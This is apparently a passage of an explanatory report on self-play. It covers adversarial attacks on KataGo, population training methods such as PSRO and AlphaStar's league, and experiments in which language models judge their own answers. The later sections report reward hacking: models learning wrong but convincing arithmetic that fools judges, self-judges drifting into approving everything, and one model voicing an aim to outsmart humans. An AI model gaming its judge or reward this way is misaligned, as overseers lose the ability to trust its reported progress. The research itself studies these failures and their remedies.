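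Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the part of this explanation about network type. They trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached about the level of top human players and won two of three games against professionals. But the attacker, after some further training, beat it in 78% of games. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it.

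This leaves self-play as a likely cause, in their view, though they don't rule out that a deeper transformer or some other network would do better. A program whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never explore such positions. Rings were rare in the training data because neither copy tried to make them, so this is compatible with the other half of Wu's explanation. Even after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, KataGo had not explored rings enough to play them well.

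### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it against ring attacks by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where one was under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo running only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it learned a slightly different ring attack that won 47% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

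Tseng and colleagues also attacked later versions and tried a more thorough defence of their own. For nine rounds, they alternated between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist that attacker, while KataGo still played mostly against itself. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the same research.

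| Defended program | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
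| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which uses no ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture, because that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule makes illegal.

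In each of the nine rounds, the defender could usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds with a little search, so it had kept what it had learned and the rounds were not simply a cycle. Each new attacker found another variation on the ring, such as a smaller group inside it. People see these variations as much the same and defend against them with about equal ease, but KataGo had to learn them almost one at a time.

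The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker was nearly useless against the program that had been through all nine rounds, once that program searched 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that learning to resist any particular attack took little computation, while finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much. They suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a program with no such weakness.

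三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". The method is to make chaotic moves that slowly wear the program down. Ke said that it works even after giving the program nine stones, and that he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness. The report agrees with what Wang and colleagues found, but it is second-hand and includes no game records, so it is weak evidence about the newest versions of KataGo.

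## What training against a population of opponents fixes

Self-play can cycle through the same strategies because each new version of a program has to beat only the one before it. Population training keeps the earlier versions, sometimes adds specially trained opponents, and makes each new version play against a mixture of them. Version 50 gains less from beating version 49 in a way that makes it vulnerable to version 10, because version 10 is still one of its opponents.

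### Fictitious play

The oldest such method is fictitious play, in which each player plays the best response to the opponent's average play so far. A developer can do something similar with neural networks by saving every version and training the next one against opponents drawn from them with equal probability.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average of all the versions always approaches equilibrium, but sometimes very slowly. The error is the total that the two players could gain by switching strategies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the error after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/2). Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten options per player in which the error shrinks only like T^(−1/3).

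Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then showed that it can be arbitrarily slow. For any whole number k of at least 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options in which the error after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/k). With k = 8, the game has 76 options, and cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 million times as many rounds. These games are artificial, though, and in rock-paper-scissors the error shrinks as fast as Karlin expected.

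Even in rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play is wasteful because it keeps adding copies of the same three throws in longer and longer runs. One copy of each would be enough if the developer mixed them in the right proportions.

### Policy-space response oracles

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that chooses the proportions in which opponents are mixed. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a good reply to a given mixture of opponents, usually by training a neural network. In a two-player game, PSRO works as follows.

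1. Start with a small collection of policies, such as a single policy that moves at random.
2. Play every policy against every other and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each player's options are the policies in the collection. Find a Nash equilibrium of this small game, which is a mixture of those policies.
4. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against opponents drawn from that mixture.
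5. Add the new policy to the collection, play the missing matches, and repeat from step 3 until no new policy gains anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, this takes two additions.

| Collection | Nash mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors |
| Rock, paper, scissors | A third each | Nothing gains |

In a finite two-player zero-sum game, PSRO eventually reaches an equilibrium if the responses are exact. No policy already in the collection can gain against the collection's Nash mixture, so any response that gains must be new, and the number of policies to add is finite. When no response gains, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game. In the worst case, however, the collection has to include every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors.

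Step 3 can also use other mixtures. Putting equal weight on all earlier policies gives fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the policy currently in training gives ordinary self-play.

Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with a neural-network version of fictitious play in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. PSRO improved faster at first, but fictitious play eventually became less exploitable. PSRO did better against a set of fixed opponents, probably because it trained its policies specifically to find flaws in others.

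In a laser-tag game, agents that learned by playing only each other did much worse when paired with agents from a separate run of the same training. On one map, their combined score fell by 72%. When agents trained against a population, using a parallel version of PSRO, the score on that map fell by only 15%, so these agents had adapted less narrowly to the partners they trained with.

Li and colleagues combined PSRO with AlphaZero-style search in their Xiangqi program, JiangJun. An opponent trained to exploit JiangJun won 8.4% of games, compared with 25.5% for one trained against a standard AlphaZero program. These figures are only lower bounds on how vulnerable the programs are, since a better attacker might win more, and KataGo also looked safe until someone trained the right opponent.

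PSRO's main weakness is that its payoff table contains no information about strategies outside the collection. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any rule that chooses the mixture from the table alone, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. In some of these games, a rule with access to the full game would need only a few additions.

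Their alternative, Global PSRO, trains several candidate policies and keeps the one it estimates would leave the collection least exploitable. It makes each estimate by adding the candidate to the collection and training new opponents against the enlarged collection. They tested it in 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. After about 154 million steps of play, the best mixture of Global PSRO's policies had an estimated exploitability of 0.046, compared with 0.193 for standard PSRO and 0.230 for PSRO with equal weights.

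### Training agents to beat opponents they already beat

PSRO stops when its collection contains an equilibrium, even if the policies in it are poor at exploiting weak opponents. The disc game, for example, is a purely cyclic game in which agents are points in a disc. If three agents are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 0.1 around the centre, an equal mixture of them is unexploitable, so standard PSRO adds nothing, even though each agent beats the next by only 0.009. Three agents evenly spaced around the edge of the disc would also be unexploitable as a mixture, but each would beat the next by 0.87.

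Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant called the rectified Nash response to keep such a collection growing. It trains each agent that has a positive weight in the Nash mixture only against agents in the mixture that it already beats or draws with. In the disc game, this pushes every agent outwards, so rock gets better at beating scissors. Training agents against the opponents they lose to would move all three towards the centre, because rock, for example, would learn to cope with paper by becoming more like scissors.

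The variant can fail if every agent has a weakness that no other agent shares, because it would then keep producing specialists that each exploit one opponent.

The researchers tested the methods in the coin-dividing game Colonel Blotto and in Differentiable Lotto, a continuous game where each player places a set of servers on a plane to attract nine customers, who tend to go to the nearest server. To compare two collections of agents, the researchers let each side choose its best mixture of agents and measured the average result.

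The rectified method beat standard PSRO, fictitious play and self-play in both Blotto and Lotto, across a wide range of training budgets. In Blotto, self-play overtook standard PSRO and fictitious play when the researchers counted all its agents instead of only the last. In Lotto, self-play came last either way, but by a smaller margin when they counted all its agents. The comparison didn't include the computation needed to play the matches for the payoff tables, which ordinary self-play doesn't need.

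### AlphaStar's league

The best-known use of population training is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight without seeing everything the other is doing. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes training AlphaStar in a "league" with three kinds of agent.

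- **Main agents** are the ones the team wanted to make strong. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against all past players in the league, with an emphasis on those that beat them. The other 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and against old exploiters.
- **Main exploiters** train only to beat the main agents. Once one wins more than 70% of its games against all three main agents, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and the exploiter starts again from a network that imitates human play.
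- **League exploiters** look for strategies that beat everyone in the league. They also save copies of themselves but restart only a quarter of the time.

An exploiter can win at StarCraft with a single trick, without being good at the game in general, as the ring attacker does against KataGo in Go. The main agents then have to learn to defend against that trick.

Fictitious play would waste many games on opponents that an agent already beats nearly every time. The league instead chooses a past opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

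(1 − P(A beats B))^p

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose p is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. It then plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of its games. A rare but effective trick therefore gets a lot of attention, even if it would hardly affect the agent's average win rate.

The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 saved agents. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players on the official server.

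In smaller experiments, a league of main agents alone reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

The team also compared ways of choosing opponents, using only main agents. To measure forgetting, they recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

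| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play forgot more than fictitious play but produced a far stronger player with the same amount of training. The mixture was rated slightly higher than self-play and forgot much less.

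The league also depended on human games. AlphaStar started by imitating people, and the team penalized it for moving too far from human play. Without any human data, its rating was 149, below that of the game's built-in "very easy" bot. Choosing useful opponents through population training could not make up for a starting policy that almost never found a workable strategy.

It is also unclear how exploitable the final agents were. They played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study a particular agent and practise against it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform in repeated play.

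More recent leagues have added other kinds of opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against a league, its own past versions and a set of deliberately flawed players, so that it learns to exploit mistakes as well as avoid them. *PopuLoRA* (2026) applies population training to language models learning to reason.

More variety does not always help. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports on agents for the card game Exploding Kittens that first copied several teachers and then improved in a league. Agents that had copied six versions of one algorithm later beat agents that had copied six different teachers. Which agent ranked best also depended on the measure, because some agents beat weak opponents by a wide margin while others narrowly beat nearly everyone.

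### Spinning tops

A league is practical only if a manageable number of opponents is enough. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this is true of the games people enjoy playing, because of how their cycles are distributed.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" describes a game's strategies as forming the shape of a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The middle contains many styles of play, each good against some styles and bad against others. Near the top, only a few strategies remain competitive. The bottom is narrow too, because few strategies lose to everything.

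In the simplest version, called a layered game, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and all cycles occur within layers. Suppose a developer keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one with a newcomer that beats them all. Each newcomer must come from the highest layer already in the collection or from a layer above it. If the collection is large enough to hold that whole layer, the layer eventually runs out of newcomers, and the next one must come from higher up. A collection as large as the widest layer is therefore always big enough, and a smaller one will do once training has passed that layer.

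This may be why some programs needed less elaborate population training than others. A program that first imitates people, or that searches ahead, starts higher up the spinning top and avoids much of its wide middle.

Real games do not divide so neatly, so Czarnecki and colleagues define Nash clusters instead. They find a Nash equilibrium among all the strategies, and the ones that it uses form the first cluster. They then remove these strategies, find an equilibrium among the rest to get the second cluster, and so on. For example, suppose that three strategies beat each other like rock, paper and scissors, a fourth loses to all of them, and a fifth loses to everyone. The first three form the top cluster, and the other two each form a cluster of their own. (Where there are several equilibria, the researchers choose the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly.)

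The paper's main theorem is that if a training population includes a whole cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster.

- The new strategy can't belong to the same cluster, because the population would already include it, and no strategy beats itself.
- It can't belong to a lower cluster either. It would still have been available when the researchers computed the higher cluster's equilibrium, and no available strategy can beat an equilibrium mixture. But a strategy that beats every member of the cluster beats any mixture of them.

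Variety matters because when a population covers all the styles at one level, a newcomer cannot beat the whole population just by switching between those styles. But the theorem applies only if the newcomer beats every opponent, not just the average one, and it does not guarantee that such a newcomer exists. In a large game, developers also have no practical way to tell whether their population includes a whole cluster.

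### A cycle of 2^1000 strategies in Go

At intermediate skill levels, a game can have extremely long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, a number with 302 digits. Their proof uses the opening moves as a code.

1. Leave the centre point of the 19×19 board empty and divide the other 360 points into two halves. Each player fills one half, and no stones are captured along the way.
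2. A player can fill 180 points in 180! different orders, which is more than 2^1000. Give each strategy its own number and let it announce that number by the order in which it places its stones.
3. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, but each player now knows the other's number. Either side can still win, since Black can either resign or play in the centre and capture all of White's stones.
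4. Write down in advance which number beats which, and have both players act out the result. For a cycle, let each number beat all the smaller ones, except that the highest loses to the lowest.

The same construction can produce any pattern of wins and losses among these strategies. Even in noughts and crosses, it can produce any pattern among 47 strategies.

The proof shows that nobody could make a training population safe by including every strategy. Self-play may still never run into such a cycle, because no sensible player would use the strategies in the proof. Population training can work in Go only if programs can avoid most of the cycles, for example because ordinary training favours strategies that try to win.

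### How large a population has to be

The researchers checked nine real games for the predicted shape: noughts and crosses, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, 3×3 Hex, Go and Quoridor on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, and StarCraft II. For each game except StarCraft, they created 2,000 agents by varying how far ahead the agents searched and the random numbers they used. Some of the agents deliberately tried to lose. Removing duplicates left an average of about 1,000 agents per game. For StarCraft, they used the 900 players from AlphaStar's league. In all nine games, the largest Nash clusters were in the middle of the skill range.

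They then simulated population training, starting with the weakest agents and repeatedly replacing the oldest with one that beat the current population on average. When several agents qualified, they chose the weakest, to make the test harder. Small populations cycled. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training reached the best agent in almost every experiment.

Three artificial games behaved differently.

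- **The Elo game**, in which ratings determine every result, needed a population of only one, which is ordinary self-play.
- **The disc game** kept cycling at every population size.
- **Blotto**, here with 10 coins and five areas, had clusters that grew with skill instead of shrinking. The areas are interchangeable, so a good way of dividing the coins is equally good when rearranged, and a strong player has to mix many arrangements to stay unpredictable.

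Blotto is the most worrying of the three for population training, because a population large enough for mediocre players could be too small for good ones.

### How much depends on the choice of strategies

The simulations did not involve training. Each "new" agent came from a list of about 1,000, while noughts and crosses alone has about 10^567 strategies that behave differently. A real learner could find strategies not on the list, including ones that create new cycles.

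The way the researchers built the agents may also have produced some of the shape. Many agents searched to a fixed depth and moved at random if the search did not settle the game. On a small board, a deep search often settles it, so the random moves matter less and the strongest agents behave more alike. That would make the top narrow even if the full game has many cycles there.

The researchers acknowledge a different problem with the StarCraft sample. AlphaStar's agents had trained to beat earlier ones, so the earliest agents lose to nearly all the others and look as if they were trying to lose.

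One missing player can change which agents rank at the top, as KataGo shows. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the ring attacker, and the ring attacker beats KataGo, nearly every time. The equilibrium among the three uses each about a third of the time, so a superhuman program and ordinary amateurs end up in the same cluster. Without the attacker, KataGo would have the top cluster to itself. Adding a program that beats amateurs and resists the attack would push the amateurs out of the top cluster again. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that it is always possible that an agent that seems worse than the others is part of a cycle nobody has fully observed.

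Some evidence for the spinning top does not depend on sampled programs. Czarnecki and colleagues designed a game with only 161 strategies and found the shape when they included all of them. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in more than a billion human games, and that players tend to get stuck at ratings where cycles are common. Li and colleagues also found it in Xiangqi, but when two rating groups had never played each other, they filled in the result that Elo predicts, which may make the game look more transitive than it is.

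Evidence from human games is also limited, because people had no reason to try the ring attack before a program discovered it. The evidence makes it likely that cycles become rarer among strong players who play in familiar ways, but it does not show that a strong player is safe from a weak one with an unfamiliar trick.

### One payoff for every pair

All these methods need a fixed payoff that the developer can look up or measure for any pair of policies, however old. PSRO needs it for its payoff table, fictitious play for judging replies to past versions, and AlphaStar's league for choosing opponents. Nash clusters only make sense if the result of a match does not depend on when it is played.

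The number of pairs grows faster than the number of players. AlphaStar's 900 or so players form about 400,000 pairs, and measuring each pair's win rate takes many games. Estimating these win rates was possible because StarCraft's software determines the winner by the same rules throughout training.

If the rule for deciding the winner changed during training, the old results would no longer show how the policies compare, and the developer would have to replay the matches. A policy that had learned to beat the whole population might also start losing to it without having changed. AlphaStar's developers had a mild form of this problem when the game's publisher replaced some of the maps a few weeks before the test matches. They played only on the four maps that had stayed the same and did not retrain the agents.

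## What happens when a model's own judgement replaces the win condition

A language model that scores its own answers has no equivalent of the StarCraft software that decides who won. Most of the experiments below used arithmetic or code, so the researchers could compare the model's judgement with correct answers the model hadn't seen. None of the experiments tested moral questions.

### What a win condition does for learning

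A game's win condition does not depend on what the players believe, so KataGo lost to the ring attack no matter how sure it was of winning. A language model acting as a judge can be swayed by what it is shown. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing earlier scores can influence a judge. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the one combination of model and task where they were tested.

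A model's judgement also depends on how its instructions are worded. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Llama model picked the best of 16 programs for each of 120 problems. Under strict instructions, the share of its picks that it accepted was 11 percentage points lower than the share that passed hidden tests. Under lenient instructions, the share it accepted was 72 points higher than the share that passed.

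A win condition also stays the same as the player improves. AlphaGo Zero's last training game had the same scoring rule as its first. If the same network writes the answers and judges them, each update can change the standard as well as the answers, so a rising score may come from a change in either.

A win condition can score positions that no human has seen. The Tromp-Taylor rules give a result for any final board, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from moves that experts would have rejected. A reward model is trained on a limited set of human comparisons, so it has to extrapolate when it scores answers unlike any of them. But the model being trained would have to find such answers to improve on its raters' values.

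### Absolute Zero

Self-play can keep all three properties outside games if software can check the answers. In *Absolute Zero*, a language model invents small programming tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter takes the place of the rules of Go. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

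1. The model proposes a program and an input.
2. The interpreter runs the program twice. The system discards the task if the program fails, uses forbidden packages or gives two different outputs. Otherwise, the output becomes part of the task.
3. The model attempts the task several times, and the interpreter checks each attempt. A right answer earns 1, while a wrong or badly formatted one incurs a penalty.
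4. The model also earns a reward for having proposed the task, equal to 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded. If two attempts out of eight succeed, it earns 0.75. It earns nothing if all of them succeed or none do.

When the model has to find an input, the interpreter runs the program on the model's answer and checks only whether the output matches the target. If the program squares its input and the target output is 9, both 3 and −3 count as right. The check can therefore accept solutions that the proposer did not produce.

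Training started from one trivial program, which returned its own input. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialized in code improved from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics, which it had not practised. Its overall average was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected.

The interpreter checked only the answers. A version based on a Llama model occasionally produced alarming reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Such remarks did not affect the reward if the answer was right.

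### A model that marks its own arithmetic

Zhou removed the outside check by having a model judge its own answers during training. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote four answers to each of a set of grade-school word problems from GSM8K, then judged each answer without seeing the correct one. Training made the model more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write ones like those it had rejected. Zhou kept the correct answers for a separate audit.

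The model had to answer without its usual step-by-step reasoning. This kept its accuracy down to about 20% and left many wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly reward.

Over three runs, self-play raised the share of answers that the judge passed from 72% to an average of 94%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. Zhou froze the original judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so a more lenient judge can't fully explain the rise. The later wrong answers that it accepted were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong.

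A control run shows that the judge's reward caused this. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct one and changed nothing else, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy did not widen, and accuracy rose by about three points.

Other judges fell for the same answers, although the model had not trained against them.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | After self-play |
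|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, which must all agree | 44% | 55% |

The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in its best run and an average of 65% over three runs. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted only 47% in that best run. Its actual rate was barely lower than that of Llama, its strictest member.

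Zhou also used the panel's verdict as the training reward. The panel then accepted 73% of the model's wrong answers, up from 41%. A Qwen3-14B judge not used in training accepted 85%, up from 56%. Adding judges did not help much because an answer that looked plausible to one usually looked plausible to the others.

When Gemma was both the model in training and its judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. The experiments did not include debate, in which a second model could point out the error to the judge.

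### Why little goes wrong when accuracy is high

Suppose a model is right with probability a, and its judge accepts a share f of the wrong answers and rejects a share m of the right ones. Then:

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − a·m ≤ 1 − a

The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, because only a wrong answer can pass by mistake. This follows from the definitions alone. Zhou's experiments show that self-play can push the gap close to this limit.

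| Setting | Accuracy before self-play | Largest possible gap | Gap after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic without step-by-step reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Arithmetic with step-by-step reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

(The limits use the accuracy before training, so they assume that training does not make the model less accurate.)

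Little went wrong in the last two settings. On TruthfulQA, the judge was slightly too strict. In the arithmetic test with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-play, but this mattered little because the model seldom made mistakes. A high pass rate in such a setting is mostly accurate, but it gives little reason to trust the judge on harder questions.

### Answering before judging

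Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject any answer it was unsure of, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and accept only a match, it accepted 1.2% of them. Both figures come from an audit of 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer.

The judge could see the model's answer both times. It was also capable of solving 93% of these problems by itself, so it had the ability to catch nearly all of the mistakes. A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, which gives another limit:

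share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

The limit here is about 7%, so if a judge accepts 71.9%, the answer it is judging must be influencing its own working.

This method also worked as a training reward. In three further runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented the false progress, but the model's accuracy hardly changed, at least in such short training.

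Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, shows that a judge that cannot do a task can reward wrong answers. A program repeatedly generated batches of code and kept the highest-scoring versions. Half of each score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge ranges of numbers that touch or overlap. The program ended up with code that also merged ranges that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge gave this code full marks and cited the faulty line as a reason.

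In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates scored highly but failed hidden tests. When the judge had to write its own solution first, no candidate that failed the hidden tests scored highly, because the judge's solution was correct.

The second task was to read lengths of time from text. This time the judge's own solution was wrong, because it accepted malformed input. Making the judge answer first raised the number of bad candidates with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. In one run, the final candidates passed an average of 66.7% of the hidden tests, the same as the judge's own solution. With two runs per task this could be a coincidence, but one would also expect it if the search had learned to copy the judge's mistake.

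### Filtering the questions

A model can also be trained without a judge by rewarding agreement among its own answers. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had a model invent problems, answer each one several times, and treat the most common answer as correct. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Some of this gain came from learning to format answers correctly, since rewarding format alone raised accuracy to 82.6% and 55.3%.

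Voting works if the right answer is the most common one. When a model is right 40% of the time, voting rewards the right answer if the model's mistakes are all different, but it rewards the wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake 50% of the time.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied when this kind of training breaks down. Their system resembled Absolute Zero, with one model both proposing short Python programs and predicting their output. They varied three parts of it. The proposer's reward for difficulty depended on either the interpreter's output or the output the proposer had claimed. The solver's reward depended on either the interpreter or agreement among 16 of its own answers. A filter, which they could switch off, admitted only programs that ran without error and gave the same output twice.

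They ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them on a "twin" task in an artificial language with 15 operations, where every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number.

| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Interpreter | Interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Interpreter | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
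| Off | Interpreter | Interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Own claim | Interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Interpreter | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |

Every combination improved with the filter on, including the one in which neither reward used the interpreter, but all four Python runs fell almost to zero without it.

Training failed in two ways. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, agreement was nearly total and accuracy was nearly zero. When the interpreter marked the answers instead, the proposer began writing programs whose output depended on things like the random order in which Python stores some data. The "correct" output then varied by chance from run to run, so even accurate marking could not teach the solver to predict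 it.

The twin task separates these explanations because its language cannot produce ambiguous outputs. On this task, solvers marked by the interpreter stayed close to their starting accuracy, but solvers rewarded for agreement still got worse. Ambiguous questions therefore explain the failure under the interpreter's marking, while rewarding agreement can make solvers worse even without such questions.

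Oddly, solvers rewarded for agreement on the Python task collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the interpreter. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, which made it easier for the solver's answers to converge.

When the researchers let through 5% of the rejected programs, test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between agreement and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. At 20%, test accuracy was still 65.1%, so a developer who watched only that score would have had little warning that it would fall to 0.4% at 40%.

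Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of training questions matters more than the reward. Their results support this for a model with 4 billion parameters on these two tasks. But the filter relies on the interpreter, so even in the run whose rewards never used it, an outside check helped determine which questions had an answer.

Even a reliable referee can mislead a learner by giving partial credit. *PhysEvolve* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) first used a physics simulator to score predictions by how close they came to the true value. The reward rose steadily while the share of exactly correct answers stayed near zero. The final system uses multiple-choice questions and drops any that are too close to call, such as when two speeds differ by less than 0.3 metres per second. It improved by up to 24 points on one kind of question about what would happen if an object were missing.

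### When training changes the judge

Zhou's model produced answers that fooled even a frozen judge. If the judge and the model share the same weights, training can also raise the score by making the judge more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls the extreme case "always-yes collapse".

Researchers trained a model to follow instructions with several parts, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". They broke each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no items and based the reward on how many items the answer satisfied. When the model marked its own checklists, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test marked by software, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps.

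Dash and colleagues identify two problems with a model judging its own answers. The model tends to overrate the kinds of answer it tends to write. And because the same weights write and judge the answers, the model can increase its reward either by writing better answers or by approving answers more often, and the reward is the same in both cases.

Their remedy combined examples with known verdicts, clear-cut cases from the model's recent answers, several votes on each checklist item, and a penalty for marking items as met in answers that had failed overall. With all four, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

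Training with a separate, much larger judge did better, reaching 85.0% after 500 steps, although the comparison is imprecise because the training lengths differed. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as a separate judge produced no improvement. Most of what the model learned about following instructions therefore seems to have come from a better judge or from examples with known verdicts.

### Tasks without a single right answer

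*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on self-play for language models and finds that most of it concerns tasks with checkable answers. It also tests how well nine models could choose the better answer in 150 cases where length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54%, about what guessing between two answers would achieve. Every model did better with a written list of criteria, which raised the range to between 64% and 84%, but someone had to know what a good answer should contain before they could write the list.

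The best evidence for self-play on such tasks comes from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026). One model writes tasks that lower a second model's score, the second learns to raise its score, and a judge scores the answers. The researchers also train the judge, using pairs of answers where they expect to know which is better from how the models produced them, rather than using the judge's own verdicts.

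- The solver's answer should be better than the task-writer's, because only the solver has trained to answer.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of the task should be better than one the solver writes in a single attempt.

A small model's average score on three tests of creative writing and other open-ended requests rose from 9.6 to 20.8 and was still rising after ten rounds. With a frozen judge, the score stopped improving after about three rounds and reached only 16.4. Results on checkable tasks, including mathematics, also improved, from 44.9 to 54.4, so the model had learned more than how to score well with its judge.

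The assumptions about which answer is better were sometimes wrong. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as an outside judge, preferred the assembled answer in only 21% of first-round pairs and 70–80% later. It preferred the solver's answer to the task-writer's in 88% of pairs at first and about 66% later.

The system's judge was an existing reward model already trained on preference data, so the system did not start from scratch. The three open-ended tests use language models as judges, so some of the improvement on them may reflect preferences that these judges share.

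### Whether the remedies carry over to values

Nobody has tested these remedies in self-play on values, so the following argument is an inference from arithmetic, code and writing.

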